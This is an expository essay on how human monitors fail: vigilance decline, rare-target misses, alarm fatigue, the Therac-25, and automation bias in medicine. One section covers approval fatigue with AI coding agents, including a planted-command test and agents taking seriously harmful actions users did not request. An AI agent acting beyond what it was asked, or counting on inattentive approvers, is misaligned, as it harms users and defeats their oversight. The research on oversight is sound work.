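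The evidence is therefore strong that people become stricter about what they report and lapse more often. The evidence that they become less able to tell a signal from noise is weaker, except perhaps when they must make fast comparisons from memory. Lapses are the harder problem for a human backstop. A clearer display or an instruction to report doubtful cases does little for someone who isn't paying attention, and a silent error provides no signal to bring their attention back. A camera in the car can detect when a driver looks away, as the Ford's did, but a driver can also look at the road while thinking about something else.

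### Why attention declines

Signal detection theory describes what changes during a watch but doesn't explain why. One long-standing explanation is that monitoring uses up a limited supply of mental resources. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in 2008 that watching for rare signals is harder than it looks, and that sustained attention drains these resources faster than people can replace them. Participants in vigilance experiments do tend to rate their workload as high and report more distress afterwards. Warm's group also recorded changes in blood flow in the brain, which they took as a sign that the resources were running down. The finding by See and colleagues that sensitivity falls more on harder tasks is also consistent with this explanation.

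Sharpe and Tyndall argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that depletion does not easily explain how fast people get worse or how fast they recover. If mental resources take half an hour to run out, a short phone call should not restore them, yet Mackworth's participants improved at once after one. Supporters can answer that the call made people try harder with the resources they had left. But if extra effort can make up for missing resources at any time, it is hard to say what result would count against the theory.

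A second explanation is that monitoring gives people too little to do. Ian Robertson and colleagues suggested in the 1990s that repetitive tasks lead people to respond automatically, and their minds then drift. The theory fits Adams's results, since his participants had many sources to monitor and showed little decline. It fits less well with the high workload ratings and with the steep declines in tasks too difficult to perform automatically.

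If monitoring exhausts people, designers should make it easier, but if it bores them, designers should give them more to do. Experiments on task complexity support both explanations, under different conditions. Jerison's three displays made the decline worse, whereas Warm and colleagues found that greater mental demands could reduce it. Loeb and colleagues found that this benefit lasts only up to a fairly low level of demand, beyond which performance gets worse and the decline returns. There may be a narrow range of demand that holds people's attention without wearing them out.

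Thomson, Besner and Smilek tried to reconcile the two views in 2015. They proposed that the total supply of attention stays the same, but people gradually lose control over where it goes. The mind wanders by default, so keeping attention on the task takes continuous control. As this control weakens, thoughts unrelated to the task take up a growing share of attention. The theory fits the evidence on lapses well and explains why an interruption can restore performance so quickly. However, it doesn't fully explain why control weakens. If control itself tires, the theory still relies on depletion, but of control instead of attention.

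Observers may adopt a stricter criterion simply because they learn how rare signals are. In 1955 Deese suggested that observers use a running average of what they have seen to predict what comes next. Many participants start out expecting more signals than the experimenter has planned, perhaps because the practice session had many, and they report less often as they learn the true rate. Craig examined 30 published studies in 1978 and concluded that this adjustment was a major reason for the drop in detections. If so, part of the drop is a reasonable response to experience, and the same adjustment would make people very reluctant to report a failure that almost never happens (the prevalence effect).

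Biology also plays a part. Caffeine and modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, substantially reduce the decline in people but do not eliminate it. Melrose and colleagues found in 2019 that jumping spiders show a similar decline, with correct detections falling from about 57% to 40% in around 12 minutes, and caffeine reduced it in a follow-up experiment. Lack of interest in the task is unlikely to explain the spiders' decline, so at least some of the decline in people probably has a more basic cause.

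These explanations are compatible, and *The vigilance decrement* concludes that several causes usually operate together, in proportions that depend on the task. The rapid recovery after an interruption and the growth in lapses are evidence against a purely mechanical draining of resources. But they do not show that people could stay attentive simply by wanting to. Mackworth's danger warning did not help, and the radar operators over the Bay of Biscay already had a strong reason to stay alert.

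### Supervising cars and drones

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) used a task closer than the clock test to supervising an automated system that sometimes fails. People sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched the road for hazards that the automation might not handle. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to those they did detect. They also found the job demanding and stressful, much as people do in traditional vigilance tasks, even though the car did the driving.

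This task is close to what drivers do when they use BlueCruise. The main difference is that an experimenter must present enough hazards in 40 minutes to measure a decline, while a driver on the motorway may go for weeks without needing to correct the car. The experiment shows that the decline also occurs when people supervise automation, but its detection rates cannot be applied to ordinary driving.

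People who supervise several machines have more to do, and their performance follows a less regular pattern over time. Researchers at the University of Central Florida, working with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, had 131 students oversee four simulated drones for two hours. In the harder of two surveillance tasks, software marked the tanks it classified as hostile. The student had 20 seconds to authorise or refuse a strike after checking the marks. Friendly and hostile tanks differed only slightly in dimensions and gun length. The software's recommendations were right 87% of the time for one group of students and 60% for the other.

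With the less reliable software, accuracy in the tank task stayed fairly stable for 45 minutes, declined over the next hour and recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes. The students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, which may have encouraged a final effort. Accuracy dipped less with the more reliable software. In the easier task, checking the software's count of green diamonds on a map, accuracy fluctuated in the first hour but mostly returned to its starting level in the second.

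The decline started late, which suggests that varied work can delay it. The students also handled messages, warning lights and unidentified aircraft. They rated their overall workload at only 36 out of 100, but felt much less engaged by the end than at the beginning. The researchers think that light work still drains people, only more slowly, and that the prospect of finishing led the students to make enough extra effort to compensate. If the students had instead lost interest and then suddenly regained it, the curve would look much the same.

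The researchers had expected tired students to rely more on the software, but in the tank task they relied on it less. Compared with how often the software was right, the students accepted its recommendations too often at first and too seldom by the end. Perhaps they ignored its advice to save the effort of evaluating it. A person whose attention declines can therefore fail as a safeguard by overruling the software when it is right, as well as by missing its errors. But even the better software was wrong in more than one case in eight, which is far too often for the result to represent a system that people have learned to trust.

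Recent research has also tried to predict when a person's attention will fail. Prendez (2026), in *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, combined information about people's circumstances with measurements from body sensors and eye trackers. In the healthcare tasks, which included reading electrocardiograms, sleep and surroundings were significant predictors. In the driving study, people took part in a virtual meeting while a simulated car drove itself. The most useful physiological sign was how much they looked at the meeting, but experience, workload and susceptibility to distraction also mattered. The driving study measured vigilance by how people responded to a single critical event, so its results are more relevant to readiness at one moment than to how attention changes over an hour.

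In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) argue that when software interprets scans or flags unusual readings in intensive care, the people who used to do this go from active searching to passive oversight, the kind of work that suits human attention least. They also suspect that team members may each assume that a colleague or the AI will catch an error, although they acknowledge that very little research has tested this. They are extrapolating to medical AI from older monitoring tasks. This is plausible where a clinician only looks over the software's output, but less so where the clinician examines each scan before seeing what the software found.

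### Are laboratory tasks simply too dull?

Some researchers doubt that the decrement matters much outside the laboratory. By 1987, Mackie had questioned whether the results carried over to real jobs. One reason for doubt is that people who monitor equipment at work often break off to talk to colleagues, write reports or deal with other equipment, and any of these might restore attention as Mackworth's phone call did. Hancock went further in 2013 and attributed the decrement to the design of the experiments. He argued that typical laboratory displays bore people and take away their sense of control, so a decline in performance reflects bad displays more than human attention.

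Joel Warm's own group produced some of the best evidence for this view. In 2005 they found that people operating a simulated drone became worse at detecting threat warnings during a session of just over half an hour. Two years later they let participants use the mouse to destroy a threat once they had detected it, and the decline disappeared. Being able to act on what they saw apparently kept people involved. Experienced operators can also partly compensate for the decline, because they understand the situation and know when trouble is likely.

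The problem was noticed in the field before it was studied in the laboratory. The Royal Air Force went to Mackworth because its radar operators were missing submarines on long flights. Industrial researchers later found that product inspectors' performance declined substantially within a single session, although Craig and Colquhoun thought that much of the decline came from inspectors learning how rare defects were. Sharpe and colleagues cite a review of military, medical, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work in which performance consistently worsened within 5 to 15 minutes. Among lifeguards, the decline could begin after five minutes. Experience, memory capacity and the number of bathers affected its size, but it occurred in every group.

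These occupational results are less decisive than they may sound. Sharpe and colleagues conclude that time on task alone accounts for most of the variation in performance, because the effects in the review are large, with a partial eta squared often above 0.70. But partial eta squared leaves out variation that the analysis assigns to other sources, usually including stable differences between people, so a small but very regular decline can produce a high value. It does not measure how many more drowning swimmers a lifeguard will miss. Some of their other evidence has other possible explanations. Radiologists were slower and less accurate after overnight shifts, but they were also short of sleep. Accidents are twice as severe in occupations that require high vigilance, but those occupations may be more dangerous to begin with.

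Direct evidence from everyday work is scarce because missed signals usually leave no record, so researchers can't calculate the share of signals caught in each half-hour of a shift. They have to stage failures instead, which makes the task somewhat different from the real job.

Hancock and Mackie are probably right that laboratory percentages exaggerate how much attention declines in jobs with varied duties, frequent feedback and real control. An airline crew that talks to controllers and adjusts its route has little in common with a person watching a pointer. Their objection is much weaker where automation has removed the other duties. Warm and his colleagues replied to such criticism that automation, however good the display, moves people from active control to supervision and so makes work more like the experiment. A driver on a straight motorway at night, in a car that steers and controls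 its own speed, is in a similar position to Mackworth's volunteers.

Laboratory experiments may understate the problem because their signals are far more frequent than the failures of a reliable system. Mackworth's participants had at least 24 signals an hour to keep them interested and remind them what to look for, and other classic experiments used about 30. The supervisor of a reliable system may see one failure in a year. That is too few to measure a decline in detection over a shift, and it gives the supervisor good reason to expect that the next hour will be uneventful too.

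## Why rare failures are missed and frequent alarms ignored

People miss rare failures even when they are alert at the start of a watch and can look for as long as they like. In most vigilance experiments the signal is brief, so a short lapse is enough to miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with X-ray screening, where the image stays on the screen until the screener moves on to the next one. Screening is difficult because nearly every image is normal. Of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America, three or four are likely to have it.

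### When almost every case is normal

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested whether rarity alone makes people miss more targets. Volunteers looked for tools among other objects in overlapping, semi-transparent photographs on a noisy background, a rough imitation of X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase the *prevalence effect*. In a 2007 version with realistic X-rays of bags, people missed 20% of targets when half the bags contained one and 46% when 2% did.

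The volunteers also answered "no tool" much faster when tools were rare. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), suspected that people often saw the tool but had already pressed the usual key. They had 20 young adults search 1,400 pictures each, and let half of the participants reverse their previous answer by pressing another key during the next picture. The table shows the share of tools that each group missed.

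| Pictures containing a tool | 50% | 10% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group without a correction key | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Group with the key, first answers | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Group with the key, after corrections | 4% | 10% | 10% |

People clearly knew about many of their mistakes, since 94% of the corrections turned a miss into a hit. But Fleck and Mitroff's data are too limited to support their further conclusion that rarity has no effect on errors when people can correct themselves. Even after corrections, the miss rate for the rarest targets was more than double the rate for the most common ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but a group of ten people is too small to dismiss it for that reason. Later researchers found that a correction key made only a marginal difference in harder searches, according to *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during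 visual search*.

Fleck and Mitroff also doubted that the effect applied to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day. A 2003 study by Gur and colleagues had found no significant effect of prevalence on how accurately radiologists detected disease. Later studies have mostly found the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites a study by Evans and colleagues that found it in trained radiologists, and others in which drivers were more likely to miss road hazards when hazards were rare.

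Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found the prevalence effect in security officers too. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the officers examined five sets of X-rayed bags for guns, knives and bombs, which were rare in every set except the fourth. They found a larger share of the weapons in the fourth set and were still doing better in the fifth, when weapons were rare again. The officers could evidently recognise weapons they would have missed under normal conditions.

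Edge cases are rarer than the targets used in most of these experiments. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports results from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. This may be partly because players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like. A person supervising an automated system has the same disadvantage, because even if the system fails in 1% of cases, any particular kind of failure may occur in only one case in several thousand.

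### Stopping early and demanding more evidence

Rarity increases misses in two ways. People who expect to find nothing stop looking sooner, so they may never look at the target. They also require stronger evidence before reporting a target, as they do during a long watch, so they may dismiss one they have looked at.

Eye-tracking studies support the first explanation. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites studies in which more than a third of the cancers radiologists missed were in areas they had never looked at directly. But haste can't be the whole explanation, because people still missed many rare targets when Wolfe's team penalised them for answering too quickly. Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010) quotes the summary of another experiment, in which 98% of the simulated bags contained a target. People reported targets too readily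 and made more false alarms, although they were no faster at saying "yes".

Extensive evidence supports the stricter criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The average is probably too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that researchers published large effects more readily, and because fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. But people almost certainly do adopt a stricter criterion when targets are rare.

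A stricter criterion can be a sensible response to rarity. Signal detection theory gives the threshold that minimises the total cost of errors, where p is the share of cases that contain a target:

c = (1/d′) × ln[ ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

If an observer with a sensitivity of 2 inspects 10,000 cases, 100 of which contain a target, a neutral threshold of 0 leads to 16 misses and 1,571 false alarms. If both errors are equally bad, the best threshold is ln(99)/2, or about 2.3. The observer then raises only about 5 false alarms but misses 90 of the 100 targets. That makes about 95 errors, only 5 fewer than if the observer never reported a target. The neutral threshold is best only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

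A person who mainly wants to be right will therefore let most rare failures pass. To get those failures caught, an employer has to make it acceptable for staff to be wrong much more often, and pay for the checks that follow.

Feedback affects how reluctant people become to report a target. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift toward "no" in experiments where people learned after every case whether they had been right, presumably because a long run of confirmed "no" answers teaches them how rare targets are. In a road-hazard experiment by Song and Wolfe, the prevalence effect appeared only with such feedback. If this carries over to supervision, drivers should be especially prone to it, because each uneventful minute confirms that the car did not need them, whereas an official who reviews benefit decisions may never learn which ones were wrong.

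The effect is also hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including slowing searchers' responses and adding a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also produced more false alarms. Planting known errors in real work is based on the same idea.

### Why most alarms are false

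With an alarm, a person no longer has to search every case for faults, but when faults are rare, most alerts are false even if the alarm is accurate.

Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of 10,000 cases, and an alarm catches 99% of faults and sounds wrongly in 1% of normal cases. A million cases will include 100 faults and 999,900 normal cases. The alarm sounds for 99 of the faults and for 9,999 of the normal cases:

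Share of alarms that are real = 99 / (99 + 9,999) = 0.0098, or about 1 in 102

Better detection barely changes this. Even if an alarm system detected every fault, only one in 101 alarms would be real. Reducing false alarms from 1% of normal cases to 0.01% would make about half of all alarms real. In general, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the fault rate for half of all alarms to be real. Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the system's threshold, but it will then miss more faults, as with Ford's emergency braking.

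The alarm in this example is still useful, because it raises the share of faults among the cases a person has to examine from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. But 1 in 100 is about the same prevalence as in the rare condition of the 2005 experiment, where people missed 30% of the targets. If they also missed 30% of the faults that triggered an alarm, the alarm and the person together would catch 0.99 × 0.70, or 69%, of all faults.

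Someone who checks these alarms has a 37% chance of finding that the first 100 are all false. If each check takes five minutes, finding one real fault takes more than eight hours on average. Someone who dismisses every alarm unread is right 99% of the time and saves those hours. *Alarm fatigue* is the resulting habit of ignoring alarms, or silencing them without finding out what caused them. It resembles the stricter criterion in visual search, except that here the person gets a signal and has learned that it rarely matters.

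People will also learn to ignore an alarm that reports real but harmless irregularities if they can't tell these from the dangerous ones.

### The Therac-25

Hospital staff who operated the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), learned to ignore its frequent error messages. Only eleven of the machines were in use, but between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the cases from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

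A fault caused either a "treatment suspend", which required a complete reset, or a "treatment pause", which supposedly indicated a less serious problem. After a pause, the operator could continue by pressing the P key, up to five times in a row. Many messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the investigation, reports that a therapist at one clinic counted an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Another operator testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. Her instructors had told her that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

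In Hamilton, Ontario, on 26 July 1985, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine stopped five seconds into a treatment, displayed an "H-tilt" error and indicated that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed P, the key to proceed, four times. Each time the machine stopped again with the same display, and after the last attempt it suspended the treatment. A hospital technician found nothing wrong, and the staff treated six more patients that day. AECL, the manufacturer, later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment.

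On 21 March 1986, the operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons. She corrected it so quickly that the software changed only some of the machine's settings. When she started the beam, the machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the machine explained this only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. The screen showed that 6 of the 202 units she had requested had been delivered, so she pressed P to continue. In the treatment room, the patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second pulse hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months later from complications of the overdose.

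Habit explains why the operator pressed P so quickly, but even if she had stopped to think, she would have had little reason to suspect an overdose. She had noticed the problem, but the code was meaningless to her and the display indicated that the patient had received too little radiation.

The message also came too late to prevent the first pulse. Three weeks later the same operator saw Malfunction 54 again, heard a loud noise over the repaired intercom and ran into the room without pressing P. That patient also died. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could reproduce the error. They found that it depended on how fast she edited the data.

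After the Hamilton accident, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make the machine suspend treatment after a dose-rate malfunction, so that operators could no longer continue with a single key. AECL instead lowered the retry limit from five to three. This would have made no difference in Tyler, where the operator pressed P only once to continue.

The older Therac-20 had the same software error, but on that machine it only blew fuses. Leveson and Turner explain that independent circuits kept the Therac-20's beam from turning on when the error occurred. AECL had replaced many such safeguards with software checks in the Therac-25.

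### Permission prompts in AI coding agents

In an opinion piece for Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, compares the Therac-25 operators to people who approve the actions of AI systems. He writes that a person whose only function is to approve what a machine does is a design failure. He also writes that the operators restarted the machine dozens or hundreds of times a day, although the highest figure in Leveson and Turner's account is 40, at one clinic. The comparison fits AI coding agents well, because many of these programs ask the user for permission to edit files and run commands on the user's computer as they write software.

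Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, by default asked the user before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A prompt that appears every time is like an alarm with a false-alarm rate of 100%. It lets the user object but doesn't indicate which commands deserve attention, so dangerous commands are as rare among the prompts as they are among the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

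Anthropic has published figures on how often users approve requests. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cited a rate of 93% in *the human in the loop illusion*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97%, and the company thinks many users are clicking by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show how carefully people review commands, because most commands are probably safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objected to nothing else would approve 99.9%. Two very different reviewers could both approve 97%. One might catch every dangerous command and refuse another 2.9% of commands because the reviewer wants the work done differently. The other might refuse 3% at random and so catch about 3% of the dangerous ones.

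Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. This suggests that they don't approve everything by reflex, but people can also reject a safe plan because they prefer another one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Someone who has examined the plan may reasonably pay less attention to each step. That saves effort as long as the agent keeps to the plan, but if the agent departs from it, the user sees what looks like another routine prompt. The paper also notes that users have to judge these prompts while trying to get their own work done.

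Anthropic measured careless approval among 1,053 paid testers by replacing the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in the session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, which Anthropic offers as a replacement for manual approval, blocked 89% of the same commands.

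This is much better evidence of poor review than the approval rate, though it probably exaggerates the problem. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake could not destroy their own files. The fall from 17% to 5% fits both alarm fatigue and a general decline in attention over time, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. It did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity from these results.

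Anthropic's comparison of real sessions has a similar weakness. Users choose between manual approval and the classifier, and those who approve commands by hand may do so because their work is riskier. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier.

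The testers' results also give some idea of how much a person would add to the classifier. Of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier let through, testers refused only 6, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

Many users no longer review most commands. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. The company still recommends that people check Claude's actions before high-stakes changes to production systems. Someone prompted only before such changes would have fewer prompts to read and more reason to read them, but Anthropic's experiment did not test this.

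## Deference to systems that are usually right

People who have approved a long run of harmless commands from an AI agent have learned, correctly, that it rarely does damage. When a system has a good record like this, people look less often at what it is doing (*automation complacency*). When they do look, they may simply follow its answer (*automation bias*).

### Looking less and believing more

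*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on automation complacency and automation bias. It concludes that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once, so that manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. For example, a driver may study the navigation screen because the car has steered well for weeks. Automation bias can affect even people who are paying attention. A physician may examine a scan carefully and still adopt the software's wrong reading of it.

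Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish automation bias, which incorrect advice triggers, from complacency, which missing advice exposes. In practice the two overlap. A radiologist who passes quickly over a region that the software has not marked is looking less, and is also taking the absence of a mark as evidence that the region is normal. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy, because making someone open every case may counter complacency but does not stop them from believing a wrong answer.

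*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied. When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

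Consistency therefore seems to matter as well as accuracy, since people can stop thinking about even a mediocre system if its performance is steady. But the failures in this experiment recurred, and a real supervisor may face only one. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, staged one failure in a 30-minute session. People with several tasks to do were worse at detecting it than people who monitored engine malfunctions under manual control. More of the people with several tasks caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, and the same was true of people doing a simple visual task. Only those who monitored the complex display without other duties did equally well early and late. Having a single demanding task seems to have protected them from the decline.

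### When it pays not to check

Checking less can be a sensible response to a good record. Suppose a system errs with probability p on each case, a check catches the error with probability d, an uncaught error costs L, and the check itself costs c. A check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

p × d × L > c

Suppose a check costs $2, perhaps three minutes of a clerk's time, and catches 70% of errors, each of which would cost $5,000. If the system errs once in 1,000 cases, each check prevents an expected loss of $3.50 and is worth making. If it errs once in 10,000 cases, each check prevents an expected loss of only $0.35, which is less than the check costs. The check breaks even at an error rate of 2 / (0.7 × 5,000), or one in 1,750 cases.

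| Chance of error (p) | Chance of catching it (d) | Loss (L) | Expected saving | Worth $2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7 | $5,000 | $3.50 | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7 | $5,000 | $0.35 | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 | $5,000 | $1.50 | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7 | $50,000 | $3.50 | Yes |

Deferring to a system that is usually right can make sense for each person and still leave society exposed to costly errors, because people tend to count only the losses that they or their employer will bear. Suppose a system errs once in 10,000 cases, and each error costs the company using it $5,000 and its customers another $45,000. The company has no financial reason to spend more than $0.50 on checking each case, although a check could be worth up to $5 to the company and its customers together.

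People also need to know p, the system's error rate, and they learn it mainly by checking. A system that used to err once in 10,000 cases may err once in 100 after a software update, and people who have stopped checking have no way of finding out. Checking therefore helps people estimate p as well as catch errors, a benefit the formula leaves out. Examining a random sample can be worthwhile even when examining every case is not.

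Deference is riskier when thousands of users run the same software, because one defect can produce the same error for all of them on the same day. The first user to catch it could warn the rest, but individual users don't consider that benefit when deciding whether to check. Simultaneous errors may also do more harm than the same number spread over time, since a hospital that can cope with one wrong dose a month may not cope with a hundred in a night.

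Finally, the chance of catching an error, d, depends partly on the error rate, p, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If d drops from 0.7 to 0.3, the break-even point moves to one error in 750 cases, and a system that errs once in 1,000 is no longer worth checking.

### When the software is wrong

The rule applies to the decision whether to look at the evidence, so it does not justify following the wrong answer after seeing that evidence.

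Radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS, and the grade helps determine the patient's next steps. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to grade, each with a suggested grade. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table combines the study's results with group sizes from a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

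| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestions were right, but when they were wrong, the very experienced group, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, were more than twice as accurate as beginners. A manager who looked only at ordinary cases would therefore see little reason to pay for experts.

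These percentages probably do not carry over to real screening. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the 12 the radiologists would have graded correctly on their own. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient depended on the answers. The frequent errors may have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be of a real system, but the lack of consequences may have made them less careful, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

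Experience offered more protection in a 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI wrongly marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. The comparison is cleaner than in the mammography study because it includes unaided readings, but each group made only 30 readings of these scans in each condition. An expert can also inspect the marked blood vessel and dismiss the mark, which may be easier than rejecting a grade for a whole image.

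An AI can mislead by marking nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. The median reader found 71% of the cancers the AI missed when working without it, but only 39% when working with it. The study was small, and the test contained far more AI errors than normal practice would. Still, this result matters most for a human backstop, because the readers could find many of the cancers the AI missed and using the AI made them find fewer.

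Some of this deference has little to do with machines. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice impaired physicians' diagnoses about as much whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Knowing about AI doesn't reliably prevent deference either. In another trial, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy could consult a language model's suggestions. Those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those whose suggestions contained none. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

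*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether feedback about results, which might seem a more promising corrective than training, reduces deference to an AI. In the study, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as hardly sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the physicians learned whether the patient had recovered.

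The physicians nevertheless gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer for both was 50. Their own decisions had helped to make the labels look right, because at those treatment rates about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover and only 48% of the others. Comparing only the treated patients in each group would have shown no difference, but a physician who remembered only who got better would have concluded that the AI was right. Following the labels was reasonable at first, since the physicians had no other information about the patients, but it was a mistake to keep trusting them after seeing the results.

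### An AI that gradually broke down

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians notice when an AI that starts out well gets steadily worse. The 48 German-speaking participants included 11 experienced physicians, 19 residents and 18 final-year medical students.

Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with a picture of the sound on the screen and a verdict from an AI. Participants read in the instructions that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier validation. The researchers had edited its verdicts so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. During the last ten, the picture also came from a different recording than the sound,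 which gave participants an extra clue that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before they heard the recording. The other half answered first, then saw the verdict and could revise their answer.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first set of ten to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong on all of the last ten and only two answers were possible, so participants must have ended up agreeing with 42% of its wrong verdicts. They would have made some of these mistakes without any AI. But in the group that answered before seeing the AI's verdict, the initial answers did not become less accurate during the session, and from the second set onward they were more accurate than the answers people gave with the AI's help.

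Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed the decline. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, while its accuracy dropped from 90% to zero.

A rough calculation suggests why the decline was hard to notice. Apart from the mismatched pictures, participants could recognise the AI's errors only by disagreeing with it. If a participant is right about 80% of recordings unaided, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's, the two would disagree on about 2.6 of the ten recordings in the first set, 4.4 in the second, 5 in the third and 8 in the last. A rise from about three disagreements to five could just as well mean that the recordings had become harder. Eight is much more suspicious, but by then only a few minutes'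 work remains.

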